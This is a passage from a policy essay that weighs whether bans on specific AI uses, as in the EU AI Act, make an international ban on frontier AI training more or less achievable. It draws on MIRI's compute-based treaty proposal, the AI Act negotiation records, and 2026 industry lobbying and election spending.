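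A missed deadline does not refute carry-over, for the same reason that low odds do not. The September statement is more informative. Several of its signatories lead EU countries, where the Article 5 prohibitions had applied for more than a year and a half, yet they asked for testing rather than a ban. They may have asked for less in the hope of winning over the United States and China. Even so, their experience with use bans did not lead them to propose a frontier ban when they had the chance.

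### A ban that works through chips

The alternative to building on use bans comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Peter Barnett, a researcher there, bases his plan on the difference between training a model and running it. In *The Closing Window*, he estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. The people training such models are therefore far easier to find than the people using them.

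Under the regime he describes, states would prohibit training above a compute threshold. Anyone with more than a small cluster of AI chips would have to move them into monitored data centres, where inspectors or devices attached to the chips would check for forbidden training. Governments would track new chips from the factory to those data centres. They would also restrict research that reduces the compute needed to train powerful models, since it could let developers train such models without crossing the threshold. Each country would let its rivals verify its compliance.

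The plan depends on having few places to watch. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and similarly few suppliers provide them with fast memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A use ban has no such bottleneck, because any of thousands of employers might buy emotion-recognition software. But by Olson's reasoning, having so few companies to inspect under a frontier ban also makes it easier for those companies to organise against inspection.

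People could keep using existing models, which Barnett thinks would make the ban less economically damaging and less politically difficult. Governments could allow this only while existing models are safe enough. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control how people ran it, for example by detecting whether a customer was using it to design a biological weapon. They would then need something like a use ban, enforced inside data centres. Barnett's plan can do without use bans only if governments act before anyone trains such a model.

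### The draft treaty and its costs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn a similar plan into the text of a treaty. Barnett is one of the four authors, all from MIRI, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the following system:

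| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning computing power above that of 16 H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. This lower limit would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and would also cover Koonin's example of an undetectable training run.

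The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the limit might be set there. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. At half speed, sixteen would perform 8 × 10^15 per second and take around four years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone who stayed within the hardware limit would therefore struggle to exceed the training limit unless they linked many small clusters or found a much more efficient method.

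Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. It could also give authoritarian governments new tools, since it involves tracking researchers and centralising computing power, although they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. They describe restrictions on research as "normally a bad idea" but necessary in this case. The halt might last for decades. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, so they claim only that it would work if governments adopted it.

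Randolph and Rotenberg present bans as an ordinary tool of public safety, but Scher and colleagues write that bans are usually not the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that superintelligence is an exception because it is uniquely dangerous. Someone persuaded by this argument does not need a ban on social scoring as a precedent. A long list of AI prohibitions might even weaken the case by making superintelligence look like an ordinary regulatory issue.

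The MIRI researchers do believe in stepping stones, however. Their treaty has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building between states and adds stronger limits as political will grows. They note that arms control agreements have developed in a similar way. The Athens participants made the same kind of claim, but with different first steps. The first steps in the staged treaty at least address distrust between the United States and China, the obstacle that the treaty will face later.

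### What a delay would cost

If a frontier capability ban becomes harder to win each year, the delay hurts a campaign that spends those years on use bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* itself warns that waiting could leave "less room, both technically and politically". Barnett describes how this could happen.

On the political side, Barnett expects society to depend more on AI and AI companies to gain influence. Investors are already building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may also become attached to AI companions, and companies may use their own models to persuade the public. He acknowledges that lost jobs or the misuse of AI could push public opinion the other way.

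The technical changes are harder to undo. Barnett rates fifteen developments by how easily governments could reverse them, and all five that he calls almost impossible to reverse are technical. One is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A leading model's files take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Another is progress in training methods. Scher and his co-authors use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of sixty, which would cut the time to about seven months.

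Suppose the chance of winning a lasting frontier ban falls by a fraction d each year, and that a use ban takes T years to win and then multiplies that chance by m. Campaigners who wait for the use ban before seeking the frontier ban improve their chance of winning it only if m × (1 − d)^T is greater than 1. The table gives the smallest m that makes up for the delay.

| Yearly fall in the chance of a frontier ban | Use ban takes 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
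|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.44 |

The EU took almost four years to get from the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021 to the first prohibitions in February 2025. If feasibility falls by 20% a year, a use ban that takes as long would have to multiply the chance of a frontier ban by about two and a half to make up for the delay. A use ban that raised the chance by only a fifth, as in the invented example of a vote in Congress, would leave a frontier ban less likely than if no one had waited. Such a use ban would be worth waiting for only if it came quickly or if feasibility were falling slowly.

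Nobody has measured how fast frontier bans are becoming less feasible, or shown that the decline is steady. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, which he takes as a reason to act early. A sceptic can reply that an unmeasured decline is a weak reason to give up measures that legislatures are willing to pass now. Leaders may also become more willing to act while technical control becomes harder. Barnett thinks those who would refuse foreign inspectors today might accept them if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe. In that case, the best moment for a frontier ban would be when leaders were frightened enough to pass one and chips were still scarce enough for it to be enforced. Campaigners could easily act too early or too late.

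The formula also assumes that campaigners work on one ban at a time, but the Global Call seeks red lines on uses and behaviours in the same agreement. In a parallel campaign, use bans take staff, money and legislators' attention from the frontier ban. Where use bans already exist, as in the EU, that effort is in the past, and any help the bans give requires no more of it. The timing argument therefore matters most in places such as the United States, where campaigners still have to choose what to ask Congress for first.

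Barnett would instead have them ask governments to record where AI chips are, keep chip-making equipment in few hands, pay for research into monitoring devices, and require developers to report their models' capabilities. None of these measures is a ban. They are meant to slow the decline in feasibility, which in the formula means reducing d. If they cut the yearly fall from 20% to 10%, the chance of a frontier ban after four years would be 1.6 times what it would otherwise be. A use ban would have to multiply the chance by the same factor to be as valuable, and it would do nothing to stop chips from spreading.

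A use ban could even speed up the decline. The OECD.AI essay recommends red lines partly because they would create "the trust needed for AI adoption". If it is right, people who no longer fear being scored or spied on will use AI more at work and at home, and Barnett expects societies to become dependent on AI through wider adoption. The effect would depend on the ban. A ban on AI companions would remove one of the attachments that he thinks could turn the public against restraint, while a ban on emotion recognition at work might only make employees more comfortable with other AI systems there.

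## Who opposes each ban, and how well organised they are

In 2023 the same European politicians negotiated bans on AI uses and duties on model developers in one law, the AI Act. The negotiations are therefore a good test of the first difference, between scattered deployers and a few well-organised developers. The duties were much milder than a ban, so developers would probably resist a ban more strongly than they resisted the duties.

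### Police and border agencies in the AI Act negotiations

After the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to agree on a text. The Council does much of its work in private meetings of ambassadors. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from those meetings. In its account, the opponents of the use bans are mostly governments speaking for their own police, border guards and security services.

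France led the effort to keep security and defence out of the AI Act. In November 2022 its representative told the other ambassadors that this exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". The text under discussion would have let only the military carry out surveillance in public spaces, and France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported France's position. The final Act exempts national-security work regardless of who carries it out, which may include private companies supplying the police. A source in the Parliament told journalists that this had been one of the toughest battles and that the Parliament had lost it.

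Governments also sought exceptions to individual prohibitions, mostly in the last weeks of 2023. The table follows the account by Maggiore and colleagues.

| Practice | What governments asked for | What the final Act allows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time face recognition in public | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a wider scope for police; Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of the ban | Police may use it where strictly necessary, for 16 listed crimes |
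| Emotion recognition | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted extending prohibitions to law enforcement | Police, immigration and border authorities may use it; employers and schools may not |
| Sorting people by biometric data | France wanted to search for people by signs of religious or political belief in cases of terrorism or violent extremism | Police may use it |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban | Police may use such systems under human oversight |

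The quoted minutes record arguments for police, prison and border uses, but none for letting employers read their staff's emotions. The ban on emotion recognition survived for workplaces and schools, where the deployers are scattered, but not for police and border agencies. The first difference therefore describes some use bans well and others badly. A police force is a concentrated interest, and it hardly needs to lobby because its minister belongs to one of the governments negotiating the law.

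*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, finds that two of these governments, France and Germany, disagreed over biometric safeguards. Lawyers also disagree about how much the exemptions will matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the journalists that national constitutions will still restrain the police. Responding to such reassurances, Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that oversight usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated.

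The exemptions help to explain how the use bans passed. Legislators placated their most powerful opponents by exempting them, and the remaining ban still protected employees and pupils. A frontier capability ban leaves much less room for that bargain, because it would prohibit almost nothing if it exempted the handful of companies able to train frontier models. The AI Act negotiators' experience is therefore poor preparation for passing a ban that has to bind its most powerful opponents.

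### Face recognition in New Orleans and Virginia

Organised deployers can also win back a tool after it is banned. The New Orleans city council prohibited police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in killings, the mayor and police leaders persuaded the council to let officers request face-recognition searches in investigations of violent crime. Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology without its authorisation in 2021. A year later, it authorised a list of uses, subject to an accuracy standard, but kept a ban on tracking people in real time.

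A police department is permanent, has staff who can testify at hearings, and can make the same request every year, citing each new unsolved murder. The people whose faces it would scan are numerous, and most wouldn't know they had been scanned, so they face the problem Olson described. In these two places, the imbalance favoured the deployers.

New Orleans and Virginia are well known because they reversed their bans, so we can't use them to estimate how often local bans fail. Both kept some restrictions, but neither ban lasted two years in its original form. A campaigner who cites them as precedents for a frontier ban would have to explain why that ban would last against richer opponents.

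### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the rules on models

AI developers opposed the part of the AI Act that places obligations on companies that build general-purpose AI. The Parliament voted for these obligations in June 2023. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft then travelled to Europe to see commissioners and heads of government, according to the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day.

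That autumn the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, the large models on which companies build more specialised products. Developers would have had to let testers attack a model before its release and submit it to outside audits afterwards. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected these rules. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) describes their alternative as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no outside checks or penalties.

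Two European start-ups had lobbied hard for this outcome. Mistral AI, a French developer with 22 employees, was founded in April 2023 and within months had met the head of the Commission's digital department and dined with President Macron. Its chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder also attended a German cabinet retreat.

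The final deal in December dropped most of the binding obligations the Parliament proposed for general-purpose models. It kept transparency rules for ordinary models and heavier duties for those above a threshold of training compute. Corporate Europe Observatory thought only GPT-4 met that threshold at the time. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable".

So far this is what Olson would predict, since a few companies with a great deal to lose organised and won. Verfassungsblog argues that the three governments' plan would have shifted compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models. That shift also fits Olson's prediction, because the smaller firms and agencies had a common interest in stopping the plan, but they were many and each had less at stake.

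But money alone doesn't explain the result. Google and Microsoft were vastly richer than Mistral and had lobbied for longer. An undergraduate thesis at Peking University, 王 (2025), *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, traces the changes in the text and finds that EU legislators made no substantial concessions on the central disputes before June 2023, despite intense lobbying by the American companies. The rules weakened only after the European start-ups became involved. The thesis attributes the start-ups' influence to better access, more credible information and values closer to the EU's own, particularly the wish for European technology independent of foreign suppliers.

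Corporate Europe Observatory likewise thinks the start-ups were decisive, though it suspects that they did some of the American companies' lobbying for them. The large firms reportedly lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations, and in February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment of 15 million euros in Mistral. The timing suggests that the two companies may have coordinated, but does not prove it.

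In both halves of the negotiation, the decisive resistance came through national governments, and France was prominent each time. It defended its police against the use bans and its AI industry against the rules on models. This makes the supposed contrast between weak deployers and strong developers less clear. It also means a European frontier ban would have to overcome governments that want their own AI industry, even if its companies are small.

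In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government took up the argument. A developer with that view can accept a ban on social scoring quite easily, and can then oppose a ban on capabilities by citing the first ban as evidence that the law already deals with the danger.

### Two counts of the Commission's meetings

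Campaigners often use figures for meetings with officials to illustrate the developers' influence, but the figures differ. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) reported that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. An article the organisation published in 2024 put the share for 2023 at 78%. The organisation did not explain the difference in either text.

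The most likely explanation is that the first figure covers only part of 2023, since the watchdog published it before the year ended. If officials had held 100 meetings by then, 86 of them with industry, the share would fall to 78% after about ten more meetings without industry, or after nearly 30 more if half were with industry. Either is possible if the first count stopped in early autumn, but hard to believe if it ran into December. The watchdog may instead have revised its list of meetings or changed how it classified the participants.

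Both figures show that companies had far more access to the Commission than universities and civil society did. But the figures don't separate meetings about models from meetings about uses, and they leave out meetings in national capitals, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their greatest successes. They also would not capture a police ministry's influence on the use bans.

### When rules on uses burden developers

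The contrast between deployers and developers weakens further if rules on uses also cost developers money. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that they do. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI made a decision that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and education.

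The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered small steps leading up to one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm would have chosen who saw the advertisement. A manager who asked a language model to help draft the job description might have needed one too. Some businesses would have avoided AI to escape the paperwork, and developers would have lost customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules on uses can be more onerous than rules on models because they reach many more people and activities.

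Their argument is about compliance rules and applies only partly to bans. An employer can comply with a ban on emotion recognition by not buying the software, without assessing anything. The developer of a general-purpose model loses one small application out of thousands. But a ban on AI companions, or on any use of AI in hiring, would remove a market that large developers care about, giving them good reason to fight it. The first difference is therefore strongest for narrow use bans and shrinks as the forbidden use becomes more profitable.

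Bans on AI uses may do more to ease later bans on frontier capabilities if developers fight them. Campaigners who win a ban on companion chatbots against the large AI companies learn something about how to beat them, and legislators who voted for it find out whether those companies can punish them. Neither group learns this from a ban on a product the companies don't sell, but such a ban is much easier to pass, so campaigners have to weigh an easier win against experience they could use later.

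The number of companies opposing a frontier ban would depend partly on how the ban defines which companies it covers. In the Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies producing frontier systems at five to ten. A fixed compute threshold would cover more companies as computing power becomes cheaper, and the newcomers would give the largest developers allies. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research, for example a billion dollars a year. A ban based on spending would have fewer opponents, though they would be the richest ones. The Sanders-Casar bill relies on yearly revisions of its threshold instead.

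### Lobbying in Washington in 2026

American developers have been expanding their lobbying quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about 7.5 million dollars on federal lobbying between July and September. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent roughly 37 million dollars since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

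The total is uncertain. Infobae (2026) found 2.15 million dollars in Nvidia's filing, 2.11 million in Anthropic's and 1.53 million in OpenAI's, which add up to 5.79 million, not 7.5 million. It attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition from tax law and the other two under the lobbying statute. That would make the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain how the same three figures could add up to the higher total. The lower total is close to the 5.9 million dollars that Meta alone spent in the quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

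The older companies, Google and Microsoft, still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first half of the year, Google spent around 6.5 million dollars, Microsoft about 5 million, Anthropic 3.53 million and OpenAI 2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google's and Microsoft's spending had hardly changed from earlier years, while OpenAI's had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled.

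None of this measures opposition to a frontier ban. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the filings don't reveal which side a company took on a subject or prove that its spending obtained anything. Anthropic's filing mentions child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Congress had at least 99 bills on AI before it, and Sanders introduced his bill only a week before the quarter ended, so the filings are unlikely to reflect a campaign against it.

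The small sums don't show that developers would do little to fight a frontier ban either. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying spending amounts to about $6 million a year, and Infobae reports that the company is seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. If a ban would destroy half of that value, or $700 billion, then in Olson's terms OpenAI would come out ahead if its $6 million reduced the chance of a ban by just one in 100,000. If it spent a hundred times as much, it would still need to reduce the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. Developers probably spend so little against a ban because few people expect Congress to pass one.

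Companies that sell AI for military use have organised too. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026) cites a count by the research group OpenSecrets that dozens of them spent over 10 million dollars on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. These firms would have reason to resist a ban on military uses of AI. A use ban would again face organised opponents, provided the state wanted that use.

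### The 2026 midterm elections

The companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center calculated in September that AI companies, executives and investors had given over 180 million dollars to super PACs and related groups ahead of the November vote. It describes the donors as an "incredibly small group", which closely fits Olson's idea of a concentrated interest.

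But the donors were on opposite sides. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First started a few months later to counter it and wants stricter safeguards. The table takes results and spending from NDTV Profit (2026) and donor details from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

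| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other supporters of AI safety; Anthropic funds a linked non-profit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
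| Primary of Alex Bores in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Two of Leading the Future's races, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported these results. Estimates of total spending also differ. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker that Stan cites, found that all AI super PACs together spent 79 million dollars across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the sum of the two networks' figures. Part of the difference may come from spending outside congressional races, such as the more than 2 million dollars that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

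Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out 52 million dollars by mid-October, of which 47 million went to other committees. Adding these transfers to what those committees then spent would count the same dollars twice.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so the gap doesn't show that opponents of strict rules were better at winning elections. Sledge reported a few days before the vote that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In one competitive race, affiliates of Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost, even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

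The winners may not feel they owe their seats to a position on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting Trump's movement, while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". McAdams was among Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, yet after the election he called for federal guardrails on AI. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

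The Bores race is harder to interpret. As a state legislator, Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers without banning anything. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, about two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. His side had the larger budget, but he came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Other legislators might still conclude that sponsoring an AI law invites a costly campaign against them.

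Leading the Future lost funding over its part in the defeat. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a plan to give the network another 25 million dollars, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in the general election. Public opinion was hostile to the industry, so a company's money could harm the politician who received it.

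Blocking a law is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future reminded its opponents that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where a minority can usually prevent a final vote. The network can therefore lose many elections and still block a bill, as long as 41 senators are unwilling to support it. Most use bans would need 60 votes too, but when large companies oppose a ban, they have a reason to seek out 41 senators who won't support it.

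### Support for rules and support for a ban

Developers were divided over regulation during the elections. The side that wanted stricter rules outspent the other, by the networks' reported totals, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was paying for advocacy of tighter rules on its own industry. But Sledge reports that it barred the non-profit it supports from using its donations on elections, so those donations are separate from Public First's campaign spending.

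Developers also disagree about how fast to proceed. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, according to the Indian news agency ANI. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

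On 29 September executives from all four of their companies, along with Google and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. According to Infobae, they promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Companies that had disagreed in public about pace and regulation could all sign because they would still make every decision about what to build.

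Supporting a slower pace or stricter rules is very different from supporting a ban. A developer that coordinates its pace with competitors still trains models, and one that submits to audits can sell the models that pass. Some rules may even benefit a leading company, since it can afford compliance more easily than a newcomer. A permanent prohibition on superintelligence would forbid the product these companies are trying to build. NDTV Profit describes both funding networks as "unabashed promoters of AI".

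The candidates Public First helped elect fit this description. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote state laws that put duties on AI companies. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised rules for chatbots and technical standards, and Celeste Maloy of Utah has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. All of these measures allow development to continue. If a frontier ban came close to passing, Anthropic and OpenAI might well both oppose it.

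The industry's divisions could still help a ban indirectly. It is harder for the industry to dismiss the danger as fantasy when its own members disagree about it in public, and a senator who supports a ban can quote the head of a leading developer on the need to slow down. Public First has also used money from one part of the industry to defend a politician attacked by another, but that politician had written a transparency law, and nobody knows whether Public First would defend the sponsor of a ban.

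### Evidence that would settle the point

American companies must report each quarter which bills they lobbied on. The reports for the last quarter of 2026, due on 20 January 2027, will help show who is lobbying, and those due in April will be more informative because Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. The April reports should show whether a handful of developers do nearly all the lobbying on his bill or whether hospitals and farmers' associations join in, as Koonin expects. The reports don't include which side a company took, so researchers would have to read them together with letters and testimony to Congress.

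Anthropic's response to a ban bill with a real chance of passing would be particularly informative, because the company has paid for advocacy of stricter rules while other developers' backers have paid to oppose them. It would have to say whether it also supports a ban. Open opposition from Anthropic would show that the split among developers over stricter rules does not extend to bans. If the company stayed neutral, or accepted a ban on condition that its competitors were bound too, developers would be less united against a ban than they look.

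Researchers could record who testified and lobbied against each proposed use ban, including those that failed, and check whether the ban exempted its best-organised opponents. The most useful case would be a use ban that passed despite opposition from large developers and did not exempt them. If legislators who voted for it then became more willing to support a frontier ban than similar legislators elsewhere, the difference between the two bans' opponents would not have stopped the first ban from easing the second.

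## How much each ban costs in money and military power

The second difference is that companies and governments would lose far more from a frontier capability ban than from a use ban. The uses the EU has banned earned little money. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in more than $100 billion a year combined, according to unaudited figures. Governments also expect frontier AI to give them military power.

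### What the banned products earned

Nobody publishes sales figures for the exact practices that Article 5 prohibits. The market-research firm MarketsandMarkets valued the whole emotion recognition market at $23.5 billion in 2022, but that includes products for cars, health care and advertising research, most of which the ban does not cover. Judging by individual companies, the trade in reading the faces of employees and pupils appears much smaller. The Swedish firm Smart Eye bought Affectiva, one of the best-known specialists, for $73.5 million in 2021, and Affectiva worked mainly for car makers and advertisers. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, stopped analysing candidates' faces because doing so added little to what it learned from their words. Microsoft began withdrawing its emotion-reading tool in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

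Scraped face databases were a small business too. Clearview AI, an American company, collects images of faces from the internet and sells police the ability to search them. Forbes reported in early 2025 that its annual recurring revenue was about $16 million, and a privacy lawsuit settlement that year relied on a valuation of $225 million. Even these sums overstate what the EU's ban cost Clearview, because European regulators had already found its scraping unlawful. The Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators had already used the EU's general data protection law against several practices that Article 5 later prohibited.

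The revenue figures for frontier AI are far larger but less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, published by Axios on 29 September 2026, attributes its figure to unnamed sources. Six weeks earlier, The Business Times had put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion a year. A single source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. These are annualised rates, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, and no auditor has confirmed them. The uncertainty hardly matters for this comparison, because OpenAI takes in Clearview's annual revenue in about two hours at the higher rate and about three and a half hours at the lower one.

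Investment is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Some of that spending would go ahead without frontier AI, and the companies may not spend the full amount they planned.

Vendors' revenue is an imperfect measure of what a ban costs, because an employer or a police force may value a tool at more than its price. The frontier figures are also worldwide, while Article 5 applies only in the EU. The gap is several thousand to one, and adjusting for either problem would not come close to closing it.

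### Police sales of face recognition in 2020

Large companies have sometimes given up an AI product under public pressure. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of them limited their sales of face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition service and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

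None of the three companies reported what this cost, but the evidence suggests it was very little. A person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC that the business did not bring in significant revenue. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent early user of Rekognition, paid Amazon about seven dollars a month for its searches, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police departments.

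IBM returned to the field when a larger contract came up. In 2023 The Verge reported that the company had agreed to build a biometrics platform with face matching for the British Home Office for about $70 million. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 promise, which ruled out mass surveillance and general-purpose products. American police could meanwhile keep buying from specialist suppliers such as Clearview.

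The withdrawals don't show that a developer would accept a frontier ban under similar pressure. Amazon gave up a minor feature of its cloud business, while a frontier ban would require OpenAI and Anthropic to stop improving the product that brings in most of their revenue.

### How the AI Act avoided military costs

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the Commission's example of a company that must still comply because it offers the same face-recognition system for both police work and national security. The exclusion therefore spares armies and intelligence services any burden, but it doesn't exempt every product they might buy.

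A military exemption would not work for a ban on frontier models. A developer trains one general-purpose model and sells it to banks, hospitals and armed forces. If the ban exempted models built exclusively for military use, a defence ministry could commission the dangerous system that the ban was meant to prevent. Without that exemption, the ban would impose a loss of military power that the EU's legislators never had to accept.

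Little of that cost would be money that armed forces now pay developers. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The total of at most $800 million is about 0.05% of the $1.5 trillion that, according to Defense Daily, Trump has requested for defence in fiscal year 2027. The military stake is mostly in what governments expect future systems to do. AI-focused defence start-ups are already positioning themselves for that future, and their lobbying has risen steeply, while Defense Daily reports that lobbying spending by Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics has been flat.

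### Whether higher stakes weakened the use bans

If the money and military power at stake limit how strict a ban can be, the prohibitions in Article 5 that sacrifice more of either should be weaker. The table compares five of the Article 5 prohibitions.

| Practice | Who had something to lose | What the ban leaves lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | A few small vendors | Medical and safety uses |
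| Untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Clearview and similar firms, and police forces that wanted their services | No listed exceptions |
| Social scoring | Lenders and insurers, which score people as part of their main business | Scoring that does not lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, including ordinary credit scoring |
| Manipulation | Online advertisers and platforms | Persuasion that does no significant harm, including ordinary advertising |
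| Real-time face recognition by police | Police forces and interior ministries | Searches for victims, urgent threats to life, and suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime |

The pattern mostly holds. The first two bans cover nearly the whole practice and hurt few companies. The next two concern large industries, and legislators defined the offence to exclude those industries' normal business. Credit scoring, for example, usually lands in the Act's "high-risk" tier, which allows lenders to continue but gives them duties. Police kept their exceptions because national governments insisted on them.

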